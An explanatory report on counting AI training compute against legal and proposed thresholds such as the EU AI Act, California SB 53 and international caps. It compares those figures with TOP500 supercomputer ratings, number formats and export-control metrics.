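# Counting training compute on scientific supercomputers against AI thresholds

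## Operation totals, machine speeds and the thresholds in force

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. The European Union, California and New York use that total to decide which models come under their strictest AI rules, and several proposed international agreements would forbid training above a fixed total. Companies train most of the models near these thresholds, in data centres they own or rent. Governments also own some very large computers, which they built for scientific simulation and which research groups now also use to train AI models.

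It is hard to tell from a scientific supercomputer's published rating whether the machine could train a model that crosses a legal threshold. The thresholds are set in total operations, while the rating is in operations per second and applies to high-precision arithmetic that AI training hardly uses.

### Counts and speeds

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation: a few significant digits, plus an exponent that fixes the size. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP is a count, and the legal thresholds are counts. The speed of a machine is in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The link between them is simple:

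total operations = speed × time

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example with the NVIDIA A100, an AI chip. Its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 312 teraFLOP/s, which is 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running flat out for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 at that rate takes some 53,000 chip-weeks. A developer could spend them on 53,000 chips for a week or on 1,000 chips for a year, and the total would be the same. (Real training runs never hold their chips at top speed, so they take longer.)

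The spelling of the units causes confusion because "flops" can mean either a number of operations or a speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses "FLOPs" for the number of operations in a legal threshold. Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* uses "exaflops" for speed, where one exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. The prefixes are standard, with tera for 10^12, peta for 10^15 and exa for 10^18.

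### Number formats

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits (binary digits). More bits give more significant digits, a wider range of sizes, or both.

| Format | Bits | Significant decimal digits | Largest value | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | about 16 | 1.8 × 10^308 | Scientific simulation |
| FP32 | 32 | about 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | Graphics, some simulation, running sums in AI training |
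| BF16 | 16 | 2 to 3 | 3.4 × 10^38 | AI training |
| FP16 | 16 | about 3 | 65,504 | AI training and running trained models |
| FP8 | 8 | about 1 | 448 or 57,344, depending on the variant | AI training and running trained models, on recent chips |
| FP4 | 4 | less than 1 | 6 | Mostly running trained models, some training |

Simulations need the long formats because rounding errors build up. A model of the atmosphere moves forward in small time steps, perhaps millions of them, and each step starts from the rounded results of the one before. Many simulations also solve large systems of linear equations, and some of these systems are so sensitive that they magnify a rounding error a hundred million times. The solution then loses eight digits of accuracy, which leaves eight in FP64 and no reliable digits in FP32.

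Training a neural network requires less numerical precision. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's many parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on a small random sample of data. The sampling already makes each adjustment noisy, so a rounding error in the third digit adds little noise. No single parameter has to be right either, as long as the network as a whole performs well.

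This tolerance has limits. In BF16 the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a parameter of 1 leaves it at 1, however many times the computer repeats the addition. Developers avoid this problem with mixed precision, in which the computer does most of the multiplications in a short format but adds up the results and keeps a master copy of the parameters in a longer one. FP4 has only fifteen distinct values and is usable only because the hardware gives each small block of numbers its own scale factor.

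In return, developers get speed. Short numbers take up less memory and need smaller multiplying circuits, so a chip can process many more of them per second. A chip therefore has a separate top speed for each format it supports, and a speed means very little unless the format is stated.

### Scientific supercomputers

A supercomputer is a large set of computers, called nodes, joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. National laboratories and universities run most scientific supercomputers, for work such as climate modelling, materials research and simulating nuclear weapons. The standard ranking, the TOP500, is published twice a year and orders machines by their FP64 speed on one test, solving a large system of linear equations.

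An exascale machine sustains at least 10^18 operations per second on that test. The June 2026 list from TOP500 (2026) has five: LineShine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Aurora at Argonne in Illinois, and JUPITER at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. The top ten were the same in the next list, which TOP500 (2026) published on 16 November.

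Dividing a threshold by such a rating gives a first estimate of how long a machine would take to reach it. At 10^18 operations per second, a machine reaches 10^25 operations in 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, and 10^26 in a little over three years. But the rating is for FP64, and these machines are faster in shorter number formats. LineShine ran 3.6 times as fast on a mixed-precision version of the test as on the FP64 version. TOP500 calls this a modest gain, consistent with a machine that has only general-purpose processors (CPUs). The other four get most of their speed from accelerators, which are graphics chips or similar chips. AI companies train on the same broad type of chip, which is a large part of why the scientific machines can be used for AI.

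Scientific work also overlaps with AI work in its use of mixed-precision arithmetic, which TOP500's *El Capitan retains 1 as JUPITER becomes Europe's first exascale system* (2025) describes as crucial for both simulation and AI.

The TOP500 is a poor guide to the largest AI machines because their owners mostly do not enter them. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is an exception. The Express Tribune (2026) cites a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, who found that Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan.

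### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes with two compute figures, both explained in the European Commission's guidance. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is a rule of thumb in non-binding guidelines, so the Commission may still exclude a narrow model above the figure or include a versatile one below it.

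The higher figure, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. The law presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of it becoming clear that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

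The EU's training compute threshold still appears to be 10^25. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, attributes the changes to missing technical standards and unfinished national governance. The best-known result is a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. None of this concerns training compute, and the Commission has a separate power to change the threshold, which it must use when technology requires. Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26.

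California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The copy in the legislation archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training took "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations work on whole numbers, and many AI chips offer them in 8-bit form. If the law counted only floating-point operations, a developer who found a way to train using only whole numbers could report a total of zero. The EU's threshold does count only floating-point operations, so in principle a developer could do this there, although Heim and Koessler point out that nearly all training currently uses floating-point arithmetic. Neither law specifies how many bits an operation must have.

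California's law also covers developers who have only "initiated the training" of such a model and intend to pass 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers must therefore forecast the total as well as count it afterwards. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

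New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). These laws may not bind public laboratories. California's, for example, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

The United States has no federal threshold in force. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also set a speed threshold for clusters, which Ansari gives as more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

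Congress may set a successor threshold. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill by the AI company Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The draft sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about a hundred times below the leading models and that the costs would fall on smaller firms. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations.

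Heim and Koessler support counting operations, arguing that training compute rises with a model's capabilities and cost, that developers can estimate it before they start, and that outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. They recommend it only as a first filter, however. The main objection is that compute is a crude proxy for risk and gets cruder with time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ansari also objects that regulators rely on totals that developers report themselves, and that no government has an independent technical means of checking them.

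### Proposed caps and speed limits

The thresholds in the laws above trigger duties. Some proposals for international agreements go further and set a cap, a total that nobody may exceed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and finds figures in four: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

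| Rule or proposal | Total (FLOP) | Speed (FLOP/s) | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23: indicates a general-purpose model | none | In use, non-binding |
| EU AI Act | 10^25: presumed systemic risk | none | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26: frontier model | none | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26: frontier model | none | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
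| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26: report to government | 10^20: report cluster | Revoked January 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft US bill | 10^25: frontier model | none | Draft |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22: monitoring; 10^24: cap | 16 H100 chips: monitoring | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25: cap | none | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25: licence; 10^27: cap | 10^17: licence; 10^19: prohibited | Proposal |
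| Aguirre | 10^25: licence; 10^27: cap | 10^18: licence; 10^20: prohibited | Proposal |

Scher and colleagues propose a separate cap of 10^23 operations on further training of an existing model. The caps on total training compute differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A public supercomputer doing 10^18 useful operations per second would reach the lower cap in under twelve days but would need more than thirty years to reach the higher one.

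Dividing a cap by the matching speed limit gives the shortest time in which a machine within the speed limit could reach the cap. That time is 10^7 seconds (about 116 days) under Aguirre's figures and 10^8 seconds (a little over three years) under those of Miotti and colleagues. A developer who wanted to reach the cap sooner would have to exceed the speed limit. In both proposals, the licensing figures give the same times as the prohibitions. Sixteen H100s, NVIDIA's successor to the A100, perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s in BF16 and would take about a week at full speed to reach the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin.

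A speed limit applies to a machine because of what it could do. Heim and Koessler make this point about the Executive Order's cluster rule, which covered possession of hardware regardless of how the owner used it. For scientific supercomputers, this could matter more than any cap on total operations. On their FP64 ratings alone, all five exascale machines exceed the 10^17 operations per second at which Miotti and colleagues would require a licence, and all reach Aguirre's threshold of 10^18, though JUPITER only just does. How close they come to the prohibited speeds depends on the number format, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify when they list the limits. Their analysis covers AI accelerators but not CPUs, so it would exclude LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500.

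## What a TOP500 rating measures and what it omits

AI training and the TOP500 test both consist mostly of linear algebra, so a machine's rating looks more relevant to training than it is.

The test is High-Performance Linpack (HPL). Its origin was "in some sense, an accident", according to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In 1979 the developers of the Linpack software library printed timings in an appendix to the manual so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take. The fastest machine of 1977, the Cray-1, solved the test problem of 100 equations at 14 million operations per second, according to MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark*. LineShine is about 160 billion times as fast, on a far larger problem.

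### The Linpack test step by step

1. The operator picks a number n, and the computer generates n equations in n unknowns with random coefficients. The system is dense, meaning that practically every equation contains every unknown, so the computer has to store n² coefficients at eight bytes each. Operators choose the largest n that fits comfortably in memory, because large problems run faster.
2. The computer eliminates the first unknown by subtracting a suitable multiple of one equation from all the others. It does the same for the second unknown with the equations that remain, and carries on until the last equation has only one unknown left. Each time it picks the equation with the largest coefficient for the job, which keeps rounding errors small. This is called partial pivoting.
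3. It solves the last equation, puts the result into the one before, and works its way back up.
4. It puts the solution into the original equations and checks that the error is no larger than FP64 rounding would explain. A run that fails the check does not count.

Nearly all the work is in the elimination. Removing the k-th unknown changes every coefficient in a block of n − k rows and n − k columns, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction. That makes 2(n − k)² operations, which add up to about (2/3)n³ over the whole elimination. Working back up adds about 2n². The rating is then

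speed = ((2/3)n³ + 2n²) / time in seconds

(The smaller term is (3/2)n² in Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, but it hardly matters at this scale.)

*HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run behind Aurora's rating solved a system of 28,773,888 equations, whose coefficients fill 6.6 petabytes. The formula gives 1.59 × 10^22 operations, of which the 2n² term contributes one ten-millionth. At Aurora's measured 1.012 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the run must have taken about four hours and twenty minutes. This one benchmark run therefore used more than the 10^22 operations at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring AI training.

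The formula counts the same number of operations for a given n, whatever arithmetic the machine actually did, so the rules have to fix the method. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* excludes Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the usual way. A machine that used it would finish sooner, and its rating would include operations it had skipped. The rules also exclude solving the equations in a shorter number format and then correcting the answer.

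TOP500 publishes two FP64 speeds for each machine. The rating is Rmax, the best speed the machine achieved in HPL. Rpeak is the theoretical peak, calculated by multiplying the number of additions and multiplications the hardware can complete per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. Many chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which vendors and HPC Challenge, a related set of benchmarks, count as two operations. No program can exceed the theoretical peak at the stated clock rate, but TOP500 cautions that Rpeak uses the advertised clock rate, and the actual rate varies.

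### The November 2026 list

The November 2026 list had 27 new systems out of 500, the fewest in its history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The table lists the five exascale machines with their results on two further tests, HPCG and HPL-MxP, which TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reported in June. All speeds are in exaFLOP/s.

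| Machine | HPL rating (Rmax) | FP64 peak (Rpeak) | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 2.736 | 0.0220 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 2.821 | 0.0174 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 2.056 | 0.0141 | 11.4 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 1.980 | 0.0056 | 11.6 |
| JUPITER | 1.000 | 1.226 | no result | 7.92 |

El Capitan would be first if the list ranked systems by Rpeak. LineShine leads because it reached 80% of its peak and El Capitan only 64%. Aurora's figure is 51%, partly because its HPL run used 9,234 nodes while its listed peak seems to cover all 10,624, as its listed core count does. Aurora reached about 59% of the peak of the nodes it used.

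Even within FP64, a rating depends on tuning and node availability as well as on the hardware. Aurora's score rose from 0.585 to 1.012 exaFLOP/s over successive campaigns, mainly because the later run used many more nodes.

HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) is also an FP64 test, but its equations are sparse, meaning each contains only a few of the unknowns. Many physical simulations also have sparse equations because, for example, a point in a simulated fluid interacts directly only with its neighbours. The computer does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for memory. El Capitan and LineShine run HPCG at about 1% of their HPL speed. Fugaku, an older Japanese machine ranked ninth on the main list, reaches 3.6% and ranks third on HPCG.

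HPL is much closer to AI training than HPCG is. Most of the work in both HPL and training is multiplying large matrices, which lets the chip use each number many times after fetching it. HPCG mainly shows that a machine's speed depends on the job, even when the number format stays the same.

### HPL-MxP and why it is not a training speed

HPL-MxP solves a dense system to the same accuracy as HPL but does most of the arithmetic in short formats. The computer first runs the elimination in a format such as BF16 to get a rough answer, then corrects it repeatedly in FP64 until it passes the accuracy check. The elimination takes about (2/3)n³ operations and each correction only a multiple of n², so on a large machine nearly all the operations are in the short format.

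Aurora's run had 57,693,696 equations, twice as many as its HPL run, because BF16 numbers take up a quarter of the space. It counts as 1.28 × 10^23 operations under the formula and took about three hours at 11.64 exaFLOP/s. A public machine can therefore exceed the lowest of the legal figures, the 10^23 FLOP in the EU guidelines, within hours, at least on a benchmark.

The HPL-MxP test uses the circuits that matter for AI and is a better guide to a machine's AI speed than HPL, but its score is a notional speed. Dongarra and Luszczek explain that the score is the operation count of ordinary HPL divided by the total time, including the time for the corrections, and that the result is "not the traditional flop/s". Training speeds come from a different operation count, based on the size of the model and the amount of data.

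The score also depends on the number format. *HPL-MxP*, a page on supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood's website, points out that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit elimination roughly doubles the score for the same problem and accuracy. Some operators began submitting 8-bit results around November 2025, and the organisers then required at least 16 bits. This may be why the June 2026 table lists two scores for the Japanese machine ABCI 3.0, 2.368 and 1.216 exaFLOP/s, though TOP500 doesn't explain them. The rule doesn't apply to AI developers, who can train in FP8 if the model tolerates it.

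HPL-MxP also does different work from training. It spreads one enormous matrix over the whole machine, and its designers chose equations that need no pivoting, which reduces communication. Training involves a long series of much smaller matrix multiplications. Between them, the chips do other calculations and exchange results, and some of these steps leave the fastest circuits idle. A training run could therefore be slower than HPL-MxP, or it could be faster if it uses FP8. Only measurements from real training runs can show which.

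### Peak speeds in the formats that AI uses

An estimate of training speed usually starts from the hardware's peak speed in the number format the developer will use. TOP500 does not publish this figure, so estimators have to multiply the vendor's rating for each chip by the number of chips.

Vendors advertise two peak speeds for recent AI chips, and the ordinary "dense" figure is the right one for counting training compute. The "sparse" figure, often printed in larger type, applies when two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, which lets the chip skip them and finish in half the time. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has a dense BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s and a sparse peak of 1,979. Developers rarely train with half the numbers set to zero in this pattern, and the skipped operations never take place.

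All peaks in the table below are dense and in exaFLOP/s. TOP500 counts each CPU core and each compute unit of a graphics chip as one "core", so one can calculate the number of chips from its core counts. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge, and CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, are much smaller than the others and are included for comparison.

| Machine | Chips | FP64 peak | BF16 peak | FP8 peak | BF16 peak ÷ HPL rating |
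|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 45,360 LX2 (CPU) | 2.74 | about 11 (estimate) | unknown | about 5 |
| El Capitan | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 2.82 | 44 | 88 | 24 |
| Frontier | 38,416 AMD MI250X | 2.06 | 15 | no FP8 circuits | 11 |
| Aurora | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 1.98 | 30 to 53 | no FP8 circuits | 30 to 53 |
| JUPITER | 23,536 NVIDIA GH200 | 1.23 | 23 | 47 | 23 |
| Lux | about 4,064 AMD MI355X | 0.32 | 10 | 20 | 46 |
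| CHIE-4 | 4,088 NVIDIA B200 | 0.15 | 9 | 18 | 68 |

El Capitan is usually reported to have 44,544 MI300A chips, slightly fewer than its core count implies. AMD rates each chip at 981 teraFLOP/s in BF16, so either chip count gives a peak of about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

LineShine's 16-bit peak is harder to estimate because the machine has only CPUs and TOP500 gives no peak for short number formats. Its measured HPL-MxP score is 7.92 exaFLOP/s, or about 175 teraFLOP/s per chip, so the peak must be at least that high. On an ordinary CPU, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. If this holds for the LX2, LineShine's 16-bit peak is four times its FP64 peak, or 10.9 exaFLOP/s. The HPL-MxP score would then be 72% of peak, which is plausible for a machine that reaches 80% of its FP64 peak in HPL. The 16-bit peak would be higher if the chip had special circuits for multiplying short numbers,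 but TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) suggests that it has none.

Aurora has a range because its peak depends on which clock rate is assumed. Intel rates the graphics chip at 839 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 52 in FP64, both at the maximum clock of 1,600 MHz. But Aurora's Rpeak works out to only about 31 teraFLOP/s per graphics chip, even with the CPUs included, which fits the base clock of 900 MHz much better. At that clock the BF16 peak is 472 teraFLOP/s. In HPL-MxP the machine achieved 204 teraFLOP/s per graphics chip, which is 43% of the lower BF16 peak or 24% of the higher one.

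Each of these chips also consists of two halves, or tiles, and software often treats a tile as a separate GPU. A tile has a peak of 420 teraFLOP/s at the maximum clock, close to the 472 of a whole chip at the base clock. A peak of 400 to 500 teraFLOP/s "per GPU" could therefore refer to either, and confusing the two makes the calculated utilisation wrong by nearly a factor of two.

HPL-MxP scores also track BF16 peak performance poorly. Frontier's score is 77% of its BF16 peak, while El Capitan's is 38% and JUPITER's 34%. El Capitan's peak is three times Frontier's, but its score is only about one and a half times as high.

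In FP64, none of the five exascale machines comes near the 10^19 FLOP/s limit that Miotti and colleagues propose. In BF16, four of them are clearly above it, LineShine is probably just above it, and the smaller Lux is at the limit. El Capitan's dense FP8 peak of 8.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s is under Aguirre's limit of 10^20, but its sparse peak of about 1.8 × 10^20 is well over it. A speed limit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the number format and whether it applies to dense or sparse performance.

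### Why no single conversion factor works

No single multiplier converts every TOP500 rating into an AI speed. Multiplying by 20, for example, roughly works for El Capitan and JUPITER, but it gives 44 exaFLOP/s instead of about 11 for LineShine, and 2.7 instead of 9 for CHIE-4.

This is because chip designers have to divide a limited area of silicon between number formats, and they have divided it very differently. The table gives dense peaks per chip in teraFLOP/s, using the faster FP64 mode where a chip has more than one.

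| Chip | Year | FP64 | BF16 | BF16 ÷ FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 96 | 383 | 4 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| Intel Max 1550 | 2023 | 52 | 839 | 16 |
| AMD MI300A | 2023 | 123 | 981 | 8 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | 37 | 2,250 | 61 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 79 | 2,500 | 32 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2025 | about 1.25 | 2,250 | about 1,800 |

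(These ratios differ from those in the machine table because they compare peak with peak. The HPL rating is a measured speed, and TOP500's Rpeak does not always use the faster FP64 mode.)

AMD designed the MI250X, the chip used in Frontier, with scientific customers in mind. NVIDIA's newer chips are mainly for AI companies, which have little use for FP64. As Dongarra and Luszczek observe, FP64 performance fell from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to Blackwell, which includes the B200. The B300 has hardly any FP64 capability.

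Lux and CHIE-4 are a good comparison because they have almost the same number of chips. OLCF, which operates Lux, says each MI355X provides 78 teraFLOP/s in FP64 and 5 petaFLOP/s in FP8, which matches AMD's dense rating. Lux entered the November list in 14th place with 221 petaFLOP/s, while CHIE-4 is rated at 135 petaFLOP/s. Lux's rating is 63% higher, but its BF16 peak is only about 11% higher.

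A machine with as many B300 chips as CHIE-4 has B200s would have the same BF16 peak and an FP64 peak of about 5 petaFLOP/s. A machine needed 2.857 petaFLOP/s to make the November list, according to the Russian computing-press article *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026). The B300 machine could therefore train a model about as quickly as CHIE-4 but would rank near the bottom of the TOP500 or miss the list. The rating can be wrong by orders of magnitude as a guide to AI speed, and the error is growing for new machines.

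### Emulated FP64

Chips with little FP64 hardware can produce FP64 results by combining many low-precision operations. The best-known methods for doing this are named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki and apply to matrix multiplication. The original Ozaki method cuts each FP64 number, which has 53 significant bits, into slices. With 8-bit integers, it needs about eight slices of seven bits each. The chip multiplies the slices of one matrix by the slices of the other in its integer circuits, which make no rounding errors, then scales the products and adds them up.

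Splitting each matrix into eight slices gives 64 products. The software can drop 28 of these because they only affect digits beyond FP64 accuracy, which leaves 36. One FP64 matrix multiplication therefore takes 36 matrix multiplications in 8 bits. A later version uses remainders from division by a set of small numbers and needs only about 15.

Whether emulation is worthwhile depends on the chip. The H100 is about 30 times as fast in 8-bit integers as in FP64, so the original method would make it slower and the later one could at best double its speed. On the B200 the ratio is about 120, and even the original method could in theory triple the speed. Dongarra and Luszczek say more generally that emulation is worthwhile only if a chip is seriously short of floating-point circuits.

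TOP500 does not accept Ozaki's method for the rating. The rules in *The Linpack Benchmark* exclude "methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic", which clearly covers his method with 8-bit integers, although they don't name it. Variants that use short floating-point numbers for the slices also seem to be excluded, because the rules require (2/3)n³ operations in double precision (FP64).

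There is a reasonable case for counting FP64 emulation, since scientists who get an accurate answer sooner may not care which circuits produced it. But some machines' ratings would then jump with no change in the hardware. For now, the rating excludes emulation and measures only native FP64. If a laboratory buys AI chips and relies on emulation, the rating will understate its machine's performance on simulation as well as on AI.

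### Machines that are not on the list

China probably has other exascale machines besides LineShine. *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) names two that never had an official TOP500 entry: OceanLight in Qingdao, with a peak of about 1.5 exaFLOP/s, and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, with 2.05. Morgan suspects there are several more. The list also includes many machines at cloud and telecom companies, mainly in China, that in Morgan's view do no real scientific computing.

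A bigger omission is the largest AI clusters, including xAI's Colossus, Amazon's Project Rainier (built for Anthropic) and Google's large clusters of its own TPU chips. A good HPL result takes weeks of tuning and several hours on the whole machine, time an AI company would rather use for training. Some of these clusters would also score badly, because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have no FP64 circuits. Открытые системы cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

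Microsoft's Eagle can be used to estimate where such clusters would rank. Its entry covers 14,400 H100 chips and has a rating of 561 petaFLOP/s, or 39 teraFLOP/s per chip. Colossus opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. At Eagle's speed per chip, it would have scored about 3.9 exaFLOP/s, well above LineShine's present rating. Its dense BF16 peak of 99 exaFLOP/s was more than twice El Capitan's.

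## Whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 64-bit one

Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so a law that counts operations must specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 64-bit one. The EU's guidelines count them equally. US export rules, which rate the speed of hardware, have treated number length in three other ways since the 1990s.

### Equal counting

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that when developers estimate training compute, "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". An FP8 multiplication and an FP64 multiplication each add one to the total.

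In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue that precision makes only a marginal difference to capability when two models take the same number of operations to train. If the total is a proxy for capability, operations can therefore count the same in any number format. Their example compares FP32 with FP16, and they cite no experiment for it, but they apply the rule to FP8 as well.

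The usual formula for a language model shows how equal counting works:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) in the forward pass, which makes a prediction. It does about four more in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 63% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

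The formula does not account for number format, so the total is 6.3 × 10^24 operations whether the developer trains in BF16 or FP8. Ten thousand H100s would need 7.4 days to perform them at their dense BF16 peak and 3.7 days at their FP8 peak. Because operations in both formats count equally, a machine with FP8 circuits can reach a threshold in about half the time it would need in BF16.

In practice the saving is smaller. Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, found FP8 training on gaming and workstation chips about 50% faster than BF16 for sufficiently large models, which cuts the time by a third. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports a gain of up to 22%.

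Equal counting is harder to apply when a model replaces multiplications with simpler operations. BitNet, a design with 1-bit parameters, needs mostly additions. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations the computer actually performs, and suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16. That would cut the example from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. But they derive 0.16 from the energy each operation uses, which weights operations instead of counting them equally. BitNet still does an addition for each parameter, so a literal count would fall by half at most.

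### Weighting by word length

Until 2006 the United States rated computers for export by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). An exporter worked out how many operations per second each processor could do and multiplied the result by a factor for word length, the number of bits in each number:

factor = 1/3 + word length / 96

The factor is 1 for a 64-bit operation, 1/2 for a 16-bit one and 5/12 for an 8-bit one. It includes a constant 1/3, so even very short operations count for more than a third of a 64-bit one.

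Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) replaced CTP in 2006. It counts only floating-point additions and multiplications of 64 bits or more. Their speed is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors (a narrowly defined class of chip) and by 0.3 for all others. This suits a rule aimed at scientific simulation, but an AI chip without FP64 circuits has an APP of zero.

The current US controls on AI chips use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which the Commerce Department defined in October 2023:

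TPP = speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length

The H100's TPP is about 15,800 in both BF16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8), but only about 4,300 in FP64. The main control starts at 4,800. Exporters must use the highest value and the dense speed, so they gain nothing by quoting a favourable format. Koopmanschap and Barten mention TPP as another metric an international agreement could use to set limits.

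CTP, APP and TPP are all measures of speed, but the same weights can be applied to total operations. In the table, TPP is divided by 64 so that one FP64 operation counts as 1.

| Rule | FP64 | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Example in BF16 | Example in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| CTP | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
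| APP | 0.3 or 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TPP ÷ 64 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^23 |

The totals differ by a factor of eight even with APP excluded. Without the division by 64, the TPP total for the BF16 run would be 1.0 × 10^26, which happens to match the Californian threshold but is in different units. A legislature that switched to weighted counting would also have to reset its thresholds.

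TPP weighting would also let developers lower their totals. A run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU threshold if every operation counts equally. If the law counted in 16-bit units, the developer could run the same operations in FP8 and report 7.5 × 10^24.

### Converting operations into hardware time

Researchers often describe a data centre by the number of H100s that would match it. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, estimate that 10,000 "H100-equivalents" draw about 10 megawatts, and judge that satellites can reliably detect facilities of that size or larger.

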